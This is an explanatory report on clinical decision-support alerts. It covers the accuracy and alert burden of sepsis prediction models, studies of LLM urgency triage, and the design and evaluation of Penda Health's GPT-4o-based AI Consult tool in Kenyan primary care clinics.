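When given the same instruction to be safe, two of these four models missed more urgent cases. Gemini Flash Lite missed ten of the 51 urgent cases with the instruction, compared with three without it. With so few urgent cases, some of the smaller changes could be due to chance. But a clinic that rewords its prompt or switches to a newer model could move the threshold unintentionally, so it should test the new version on old messages first.

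### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent patients that the software flags. Specificity is the share of non-urgent patients that it correctly leaves unflagged. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that point to a real problem, depends on both of these and on prevalence, which is how common urgent problems are:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

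Suppose 1,000 patients write to a clinic and 20 of them (2%) have an urgent problem. Software with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 16 of the 20 urgent patients, but also 98 of the 980 others. Only 16 of the 114 alerts are real, so the positive predictive value is 14%. False alerts outnumber true ones by about six to one because non-urgent patients far outnumber urgent ones.

If a better model raises specificity to 98% and leaves sensitivity unchanged, false alerts drop to about 20 and the predictive value rises to 45%. A clinic that instead sets a stricter threshold on its old model will probably lose some true alerts as well. The last row of the table shows the result if sensitivity falls to 60%.

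| | Urgent patients flagged | Urgent patients missed | False alerts | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 16 | 4 | 98 | 14% |
| Better model | 16 | 4 | 20 | 45% |
| Old model, stricter threshold | 12 | 8 | 20 | 38% |

The stricter threshold doubles the number of urgent patients the software misses, but it could still be the better choice, depending on how clinicians respond. If they act on only half of the alerts at the looser threshold, where most are false, 8 of the 16 urgent patients flagged get help. If they act on 90% of the alerts at the stricter threshold, where fewer are false, about 11 of the 12 flagged get help. These response rates are invented, but a clinic that sets its threshold by sensitivity alone assumes that clinicians will act on every alert.

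The accuracy in the example is realistic. Tuttle and colleagues tested the second Epic model on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston, where sepsis occurred in 3.3%. At a threshold of 25, the model had a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and a positive predictive value of 14.5%. Accuracy in individual wards can differ greatly from these averages. Among patients over 69, specificity was only 67.8%, so the model flagged almost a third of those who did not develop sepsis.

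### What override rates can show

A clinician overrides an alert by dismissing it without doing what it recommends. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes research in which override rates for drug interaction warnings ranged from 49% to 96% across health systems, with a median of 87%. Even perfect judgment can produce a high override rate. In the example above, a clinician who judged all 114 alerts correctly would override 98 of them, or 86%.

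*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists good reasons to override an alert, including a duplicate message, a known exception and a justified clinical decision. Some alerts also reach the wrong person or arrive at the wrong time. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that prompted physicians to verify a new patient's home medications before the pharmacists had finished their part. More care from physicians would not have fixed the timing. To find out whether clinicians are careless, a hospital has to review a sample of overridden alerts and count how many deserved a response.

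Bad alerts can do harm even when clinicians are right to dismiss them. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people who receive, design or approve alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One clinician described allergy warnings that appear with every opioid order because someone once recorded itching, a common side effect, as an allergy. Dismissing such a warning takes the same click as dismissing a real one, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that the click can become a habit.

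The number of alerts also seems to matter. Ancker and colleagues, cited in the review of shared decision support, found that clinicians paid less attention to each alert when a patient's visit produced more of them. This fits alert fatigue, but patients with many alerts also tend to be complicated cases, so their clinicians may have been busier. Khan and Schnipper cite a large health system where, each month, interruptive alerts appeared 53,106 times on hospital wards and took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time. That is roughly five seconds per alert, rarely enough time to check the chart.

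The interviews suggest why hospitals keep alerts that few people use. Committee members worried about being blamed for a missed safety problem, and one said the balance was tilted heavily towards alerting too much. An information systems employee considered an alert very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time. Staff also had little time to review old alerts. Only a small fraction of the clinicians the researchers contacted took part, so people with strong feelings about alerts may be overrepresented.

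Removing alerts can help. One academic medical center found that its system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission and that 92% of them were clinically insignificant. It withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria, which cut alerts by 75% and improved acceptance, according to the review of shared decision support. This was a redesign at one hospital, not a randomised trial. Higher acceptance also doesn't prove that patients were safer, since the hospital could have removed a few useful alerts too.

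Clinicians at Brigham and Women's suggested less disruptive alerts, such as a flag that does not stop their work or a batch of minor alerts to review in the afternoon. They were more willing to accept interruptions and false alarms for dangerous conditions. Although sepsis is dangerous, they rarely found the sepsis alerts accurate or informative.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Sepsis seems well suited to automatic alerts because early treatment saves lives and the first signs are easy to miss. Sepsis alerts also taught hospitals how misleading a vendor's accuracy figures can be. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that Epic's first model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan.

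Researchers often summarise such a model's performance by its AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well its scores separate patients who develop a condition from those who do not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

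Much of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that the model had therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. A model like this can score well in testing even if its alerts give nurses little new information.

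*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the Michigan study, also reports that the model flagged 18% of all hospitalised patients. Yet of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it identified only 183 (7%) who had not received antibiotics in time. That 7% is probably more useful to a hospital than the AUC, because an alert adds little when the patient is already being treated.

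### What replaced it

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the company trained it to recognise sepsis by an international consensus definition. Hospitals can also tune it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations still used the original.

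Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters. The second version did better than the original at all four health systems, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, its positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

In these figures, each hospital stay counts once, and an alert counts as correct if the patient developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. But a nurse sees repeated alerts and needs to know what to do in the next few hours. When the researchers looked only 12 hours ahead, they found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis.

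Tuttle and colleagues compared the two ways of counting on the same patients. They first judged the model by each patient's highest score, using only the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUC of 0.86. When they checked the scores hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC dropped to 0.62 and the predictive value fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. Epic had not tuned this version to local patients, and the tuned versions in the four-system study did better on similar measures. Still, a hospital that buys a model based on per-patient figures will probably get more false alerts than it expects.

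Hospitals can mute repeated alerts for a few hours to reduce the burden on clinicians. The four-system study recommends this, and in its simulation, muting for eight hours after each alert cut the total substantially. But Tuttle and colleagues found that with eight-hour muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, which is close to chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alert, and the muting that follows can hide a true one a few hours later. Muting seems safer for an alert about something that does not change, such as an old allergy, than for one about a patient who may be getting worse.

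### Sepsis alerts with better results

Some sepsis alerts have been followed by fewer deaths. Boussina and colleagues estimated that 9.5% of sepsis patients died after UCSD introduced COMPOSER's alerts, and that 11.4% would have died without them. COMPOSER produced only 1.65 alerts per nurse per month, and nurses' responses stayed consistent over five months.

The second figure is a statistical projection. The actual death rate before the alerts was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the projection that deaths would have risen without the alerts. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two emergency departments. Patients received antibiotics sooner when nurses chose to notify a physician, but nurses may have been most likely to call about the patients who looked sickest.

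TREWS is a sepsis alert that asks a clinician to confirm it. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that, among 6,877 patients at five hospitals, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours. Clinicians who responded quickly may have been less busy or better at treating sepsis, which could explain part of the difference.

Randomised trials give firmer evidence about how quickly patients get treatment. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% without it. In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) describe a smaller US trial of 598 emergency patients,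 in which the alert also notified a pharmacist. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others, and spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks.

Boussina and colleagues describe what appears to be the same trial and identify the software as Epic's sepsis score. If so, a model with poor accuracy still helped patients when its alerts reached someone who could speed up treatment. Taj and colleagues likewise conclude that the benefit depends as much on who receives an alert and what they do as on the model's accuracy. They also cite a 19-hospital programme in which nurses working remotely reviewed hourly risk scores for general deterioration. Mortality after an alert was 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet started the programme. That comparison was not randomised, but the arrangement makes sense because someone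 whose main job is to assess alerts reviews them before they reach a busy ward.

The meta-analysis *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. Overall, the evidence that alerts speed up treatment is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. Taj and colleagues reviewed nine studies of AI tools, and four reported lower mortality, but three of those four were not randomised.

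### LLMs and the first complaint

Recent tests of LLM triage suggest that models rely too heavily on the problem a patient mentions first. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on conversations between emergency nurses and patients. The models rated urgency on a five-level scale, first after the opening exchange about the main complaint and then at four later points.

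The researchers measured agreement with the correct ratings on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Models given a complete written record scored between 0.59 and 0.70. They did worse with conversations and mostly did not improve as they read more. In a further test with 50 conversations, the models and three expert clinicians could choose when to commit to a rating. The clinicians usually waited longer and scored about 0.9, while the best model scored 0.295.

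The researchers removed parts of the conversation to find out which ones mattered. Deleting the opening exchange changed the models' accuracy at every later point, while deleting later exchanges made almost no difference. When the researchers moved the opening exchange to the end, accuracy returned to its usual level once the models reached that exchange. The complaint itself therefore seems to drive the rating, even when it does not come first.

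When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to list warning signs from the rest of the conversation, they listed more in the urgent cases than in the mild ones, so the models had not simply overlooked the later information. But the four open models gave the correct rating a lower probability as the conversation went on. Letting the models reason at length before answering did not solve the problem.

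This pattern is worrying for patients like Mrs Pritchard, who mentioned black stools near the end of a chat that was mostly about her knees. A model could list the black stools if asked and still label the conversation routine. A second LLM might not be much of a safeguard, since the six models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the correct ratings.

An LLM wrote most of the conversations in this study, but the models showed the same pattern in 50 that clinicians had written. The experts' scores may overstate how accurate triage is in practice, where conditions are messier. *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, 2026) cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which nurses' ratings were wrong in 32.2%, though they were too low in only 3.3%.

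### Misses that come with confidence

Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models on conversations they generated from 4,041 real emergency visits. Each model read a finished conversation and predicted the urgency rating in the patient's record. The models rated between 34% and 62% of patients as less urgent than the record did. GPT-5.6 did so for 37% of patients, and Claude Fable 5, which had the best overall agreement, did so for 41%. Errors in the record may explain some of these differences, but probably not most of them if nurses rarely rate patients too low.

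Sending uncertain cases to a nurse may not catch a model's worst mistakes. The researchers measured how confident models were when they gave one of the two lowest ratings to a patient whose record had one of the two highest. Most of the models with enough of these errors to compare were at least about as confident as when they were right. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident when they made these errors, so a confidence threshold might work for them, but a hospital would need to test this for the exact model it uses.

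CARE-BENCH also includes test cases in which the patient had not yet given enough information for anyone to judge the urgency. The models asked for the missing facts in only 33.5% of these cases with the short instruction and 19.0% without it. They most often recommended a non-urgent appointment. If a clinic turned such a reply into a flag, the label would look like a judgement about the patient, even though the model lacked the facts to make one.

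Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 both to draft the cases and to classify the replies. A doctoral student and a medical trainee checked the cases that needed human judgement. Urgent cases made up 19% of the test, far more than in most clinics. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 caught 90.2% of them and wrongly treated 16.5% of the rest as urgent. At the same rates, a clinic with 20 urgent messages in 1,000 would get about 18 true alerts and 162 false ones, so only about 10% of alerts would be correct. The model would probably do better in a real inbox, which contains many refill requests and other easy messages, but the benchmark alone cannot show how much better.

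LLMs may be more useful for finding facts in notes than for judging urgency by themselves. In a newer version of COMPOSER, an LLM reads the notes only when the numerical score is in an uncertain middle range. The LLM extracts signs and symptoms, which separate calculators use to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. Among 754 emergency patients, adding this step raised the predictive value from 25% to 58%, while sensitivity stayed at 71%. In an earlier test, an LLM that looked for sepsis using only the notes caught 34% of cases.

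About 18% of the 754 patients had sepsis, so the predictive value would be lower in a hospital where the condition is less common. But some of the false alerts were useful. Two clinicians reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert appeared.

### What the absence of a flag means

In the clinic with 1,000 messages, the original software leaves 886 patients unflagged, and 882 of them (99.5%) have no urgent problem. That figure is high mainly because 98% of all the patients have no urgent problem. Similarly, at Tufts, 98.5% of unflagged patients did not develop sepsis, compared with 96.7% of all patients.

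Some patients have no flag because the software never produced a usable score. Epic's second sepsis model does not give reliable scores in the first hour without a complete blood count. Among sepsis patients at the University of Michigan, 30% met the criteria for sepsis during that hour without a blood count, and the four-system study excluded them from its accuracy figures. The model caught 60% of the remaining sepsis cases, or about 42% of all cases if the excluded patients count as missed.

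When no alert appears, a clinician may not be able to tell whether the score was low, just under the threshold or missing, or whether the software muted the alert or sent it to a colleague. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, an algorithm designed to label unfamiliar cases "indeterminate" instead of giving them a score. The label can prevent false reassurance only if clinicians see it. The risk of false reassurance is probably greater when a system marks patients green, as Penda Health's traffic-light alerts in Kenya do, than when it shows nothing.

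Staff may also take longer to read a message if an emergency flag like the one in CARE-link fails to appear, because they expect the software to have picked out anything serious. The students in Skitka's flight simulator similarly relied on their aid to alert them to events.

The absence of a flag should reassure a clinician least when she already suspects a problem. Suppose a nurse thinks a patient has a 30% chance of sepsis, and the software, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, shows no flag. If the software's errors are unrelated to whatever worried the nurse, the chance falls to about 9%, which is still far too high to send the patient home without reassessing them.

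## The AI Consult alert system in Kenyan clinics

AI Consult is an LLM tool used at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. While a clinician writes up a visit, the tool checks the record for likely mistakes in the history, tests, diagnosis or treatment. Researchers have followed it from its design through to its effect on patients, which few studies of alert systems do.

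Penda's clinics see more than 1,000 patients a day, and clinical officers provide most of the care. They study for three years and work a fourth year as supervised interns, then diagnose and prescribe on their own, often with no specialist to ask. A second opinion from software may help them more than it would help a doctor in a large teaching hospital.

### From a button to an automatic check

The first version, launched in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician pressed a button. In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found that its use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. Some clinicians saved it for difficult cases and skipped it when they felt confident. This weakens it as a safety check, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to press the button.

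Clinicians who asked for advice often did not use it. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had used the button. In 62% of them, the advice led to no change in the notes. In 362 visits, clinicians kept to a potentially harmful plan despite helpful guidance from the AI. Penda had seen the same thing in a smaller audit of its own, and in January 2025 it replaced the button with a version that runs automatically during every visit.

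### How an alert reaches the clinician

Penda's record has separate fields for the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medications. When a clinician types in one of these fields and then leaves it, the software sends everything written so far, without the patient's name or other identifiers, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the accompanying prompt, which contains facts about Penda's clinics, a summary of the relevant guidelines, and examples of notes that should receive each of three colours. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

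Green means no concerns, and the clinician sees only a tick. Yellow means a moderate concern and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. Red means a serious concern and is the only interruptive alert, opening a pop-up that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. After acknowledging it, the clinician can still leave the plan unchanged. If she changes the plan, the software calls the model again and may get a different colour.

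In one case, a clinician saw a 17-month-old child with diarrhoea and prescribed rehydration salts and metronidazole, a drug that treats certain bacterial and parasitic infections. The laboratory had found no parasites in the child's stool. AI Consult displayed a red alert with advice to stop the metronidazole, and the clinician removed it from the prescription. The alert was easy to check because the stool result was in the same short record.

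Penda chose GPT-4o partly because it was fast. Models that reason at length before answering might have given better advice about hard cases, but it could have come too late to inform the clinician's decision.

### Faults found in testing

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the alerts right. In an early design, the software called the model only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was uncomfortable retracting it. Penda then had the software call the model when the clinician left a field in the record. This worked only for clinicians who typed during the visit. Some were used to writing their notes later, when the patient might already be collecting the medicines, so Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

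The new trigger created a loop. If a red alert about an earlier field appeared while a clinician was still writing the clinical notes, the software treated her click to acknowledge it as a sign that she had finished, and sent the incomplete notes to the model. The model then returned another red alert because information was missing. Engineers fixed this by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a call to the model.

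Early prompts also produced too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The missing questions were reasonable, but Penda thought it unrealistic for its clinicians to change how they worked enough to ask and record all of them. Penda rewrote the prompt to be more lenient about history while keeping red alerts for missing vital signs. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool at first also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take, so the vital signs rule needed an exception. The more lenient prompt also lets clinicians skip some history questions that would have mattered.

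Slow responses became a problem only after the launch, when many clinicians were using the tool at once. Penda's staff discovered the delay by sitting with clinicians in every clinic as they worked. Engineers rewrote the code, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

A smaller fault was that the first design showed nothing when the model found no problem and returned green, so clinicians waited in case an alert was coming. A later design showed a green tick, which let them move on.

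### The "left in red" rate

Penda tracked clinicians' responses using the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last result was red for at least one part of the record, such as the diagnosis or treatment. A visit that starts red and ends yellow or green does not count. A high rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, saw them without reading them, or read them and disagreed.

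To judge whether a rate was high, Penda needed to know how often visits would end in red if nobody saw any alerts. Clinicians often fill gaps in a note as they go, even without a warning. From 30 January 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinical officers in each clinic. For the others, it ran the software in shadow mode, which logged alerts without showing them.

At first, 35–40% of visits ended in red in both groups, so the alerts were making almost no difference. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found most of them good. Without the shadow-mode figures, they might have counted every red alert that turned yellow as a success for the tool.

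In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to respond to the alerts. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and gave weekly coaching, and training sessions covered real cases in which an alert had improved a patient's care. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and showed them which tenth of their peers they ranked in. Many were surprised by how they compared. The left-in-red rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in shadow mode.

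Much of this gap existed before clinicians had responded to any result. By the end of the study, the share of visits in which the first result for at least one part of the record was red had fallen from 45% to about 35% in the AI group, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned the slightly different skill of anticipating what GPT-4o looks for in a note.

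The campaign did not work for everyone. Clinicians with the highest "left in red" rates got worse towards the end and may have stopped paying attention to the tool.

### Whether the target encouraged uncritical acceptance

A clinician can lower her "left in red" rate by correcting a mistake, accepting bad advice, or adding a sentence that clears the red alert without changing the patient's care. Penda could not use the rate to distinguish between these cases.

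One clinician complained that the alert stayed red when injections were prescribed, even with a note that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. If the explanation was sound, the clinician was right to leave the alert red, but doing so counted against them in the ranking. By the end of the study, a tenth of the clinicians left no visits in red. That is a little too low, because physicians in a later review judged about one red alert in 25 to be unsafe or inappropriate, and a clinician who rejected such advice would often leave the visit in red.

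The safety review by Agweyu and colleagues gives another reason to worry, although it covers the button version, before Penda ranked anyone. Clinicians fully or partly adopted 67 of the AI's 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but acted on only 22% of the beneficial ones. These figures probably make clinicians look more gullible than they were. A later audit of the cases flagged as major found that in most, the AI had failed to catch something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could "adopt" such advice by doing nothing, whereas acting on good advice usually meant changing the plan. Still, there is no sign in the figures that clinicians were good at filtering out bad advice.

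However, errors fell further once the campaign began. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and from March they made 12.7% fewer. The faster software explains some of this improvement. But if the target had led clinicians to accept a lot of bad advice, the gap should have narrowed.

The value of clearing a red alert also depended on whether it concerned diagnosis, treatment or tests. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of visits from both groups found an error in 46.2% of diagnoses left in red and 20.5% of those left in green. For treatment, the figures were 68.1% and 33.6%. For tests, they were 29.4% and 30.7%, so the colour gave no useful information about whether the clinician had ordered the right ones. Pressing clinicians to clear red alerts about tests probably did little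 for patients.

On balance, the target seems to have helped, because most of the alerts that Penda's clinicians were ignoring were good. The same target would be riskier with a less accurate tool. Penda could have made the target safer by not counting alerts that a clinician had overridden for a good reason, but someone would have had to read the reasons.

### The 2025 study of errors

The physicians' ratings come from a study that Penda and OpenAI carried out during the rollout. It covered about 39,600 visits to 15 clinics, where 57 clinical officers had AI Consult and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which group each came from or that the study was about AI.

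From March onwards, officers with AI Consult made 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors, 12.7% fewer treatment errors, 31.8% fewer errors in taking the history and 10.3% fewer errors in ordering tests. In absolute terms, diagnostic errors fell from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from roughly 57% to 49%, which is about one diagnostic error fewer for every 18 visits and one treatment error fewer for every 14.

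These are large effects for a single tool, but OpenAI had an interest in the results. It sells the model, paid for the study, chose the physician raters, took part in the analysis and reporting, and advised Penda on the tool's further development. Hiding the groups from the raters protects well against bias in the ratings, but not against bias in the choice of what to measure or emphasise. The raters also disagreed fairly often about whether a visit contained an error.

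A more basic problem is that the raters saw only what the clinician had written. If a clinician missed a symptom, the visit could still look sound. AI Consult also led clinicians to write fuller notes, with a median length of about 600 characters by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group. Some of the apparent improvement in care may therefore come from more complete documentation. This matters most for history-taking, where the reduction in errors was largest. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) instead used on-site physicians and laboratory tests to evaluate a similar tool in two Nigerian clinics.

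When OpenAI's own models did the same rating task, their ratings showed a larger drop in treatment errors, of 19–22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians in the AI group had been writing notes for an LLM to assess.

The improvement came with longer visits. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. The extra time was concentrated in visits where the software called the model many times, which suggests that clinicians spent it responding to the results.

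Patients did not report a clear benefit. When called about eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician in the shadow-mode group. The software had logged several red alerts recommending further assessment of the heart and lungs, but nobody saw them. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died early in the rollout. The model had recommended oxygen, but at that stage the red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had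 seen and followed the advice. They found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer documented errors meant fewer patients getting worse. They enrolled 9,691 patients across all 16 clinics between April and July 2025 and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

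The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which for an outcome this rare means about 23% fewer failures with AI Consult. The interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial neither showed that AI Consult prevents treatment failure nor ruled out a worthwhile benefit.

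The trial was too small to determine whether AI Consult reduces failures. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, but few primary care interventions have an effect that large. They write that failures were less common than they had expected, but the rate without AI was almost exactly the 2% they had assumed. The larger problem seems to have been that they expected too large an effect. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimated that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

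### How the raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw percentages slightly favour working without AI, while the adjusted odds ratio favours AI Consult. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread differently across clinics. The table shows an invented example with two clinics.

| Treatment failures | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with healthier patients | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
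| Clinic with sicker patients | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) | 80 of 2,500 (3.2%) |
| Total | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) | 92 of 4,000 (2.3%) |

The AI group has 20% fewer failures in each clinic but more failures in total, because most of its patients attend the clinic where failures are common. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

Differences between clinics could have distorted the trial's raw comparison, because the trial randomised clinical officers, who saw whoever came to their clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients were in the group without AI and 90 were in the group with it. At Zimmerman, the largest clinic, 401 were in the group without AI and 1,088 were in the group with it. If failures were more common at clinics like Zimmerman than at clinics like Pipeline, the raw comparison was biased against AI Consult.

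The adjusted result is therefore the better guide, but it depends a good deal on the statistical model because the trial recorded only 196 failures, fewer than two per clinical officer. The estimates for individual clinics favoured AI Consult in 14 of 16, but these are not 16 separate pieces of evidence because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average. News reports of a 23% decrease in failures describe the adjusted estimate, while the actual count was slightly higher with AI.

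### Why better notes need not change outcomes

The physicians on the panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. Notes written with AI Consult had about 70% greater odds of a higher rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness. There are several reasons why this difference might not show up two weeks later.

Most of these patients would have recovered anyway. Infections were the most common problem, and 98% of patients had no treatment failure with or without AI. A better diagnosis can also matter well beyond the 14 days over which treatment failure was measured. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast, and she heard a murmur that led a specialist to diagnose a heart defect. Finding the defect may change the boy's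 life, but he might well have had no treatment failure in those 14 days if she had missed it.

Patients do not notice some good clinical decisions and dislike others. In the 2025 study, patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). People who expect an antibiotic may be dissatisfied when a clinician rightly refuses one. An outcome that includes returning with unresolved symptoms could partly reflect that dissatisfaction.

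The notes may also have improved more than the care did. The software let clinicians copy parts of the AI's suggestions into the record, so the panel may have given clinicians credit for GPT-4o's wording. The trial found little change in the specific decisions it examined. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it, and clinicians were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or start treating it. Average spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run.

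The clinicians may not have used the tool enough. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial added no incentives to follow the advice. Many officers in the control group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult. If they learned from it, the difference between the groups would have been smaller.

### What clinicians did with 1,000 red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial in detail. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in another 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. It judged 4.2% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree and was neutral about the rest.

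These figures do not mean that the alerts had a positive predictive value of 91.8%, because advice to record a missing detail can be appropriate even when the patient is receiving the right treatment. Njeri found the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time, though seldom wrong. Her impression and the panel's ratings could both be accurate.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. They acted on at least some of it in more than three-quarters of cases, far more often than clinicians usually act on drug interaction warnings. Yet the panel judged 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues give the counts underlying this figure in a diagram.

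| Clinician's response to the advice | Panel found it justified | Panel found it unjustified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed fully | 180 | 15 |
| Followed partly | 86 | 487 |
| Did not follow | 18 | 214 |
| Total | 284 | 716 |

The panel judged whether the clinician had good reason to follow or not follow the advice, so the 71.6% figure is not the share of patients who received the wrong treatment. In 701 of the 716 unjustified decisions, the clinician left out some or all of what the AI recommended. Most of these clinicians followed part of the advice, for example by stopping a drug but not ordering a suggested test, and the panel saw no good reason for leaving out the rest.

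Some clinicians may have had unrecorded reasons for not following the advice. A patient might have been unable to pay for a test or have refused it, or the pharmacy might have run out of a drug. The panel also saw the AI's advice when it judged the clinicians, so automation bias may have affected its judgments. Even so, the panel supported the clinician in only 18 of the 232 cases where the advice was rejected outright. Unrecorded reasons would have to be very common to explain all the others.

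The main problem with red alerts at Penda was therefore that clinicians did too little in response to good advice. Unjustified full acceptance was less common, with 15 cases, but clinicians had few chances to make that mistake because the panel rated only 42 pieces of advice as unsafe or inappropriate.

The review covered only red alerts, so it cannot show how often AI Consult missed a problem. The 2025 study gives some idea, since its raters found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the tool's final rating for treatment was a green tick.

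## Interface designs that help clinicians check AI output

Penda's clinicians could check an alert quickly when the evidence was in the same short record. In a hospital chart, a physician who doubts one sentence of a summary may have to search dozens of notes for its source. Some interface designs shorten that search, while others point out likely errors or make clinicians think about the patient before they see the AI's text.

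### Citations

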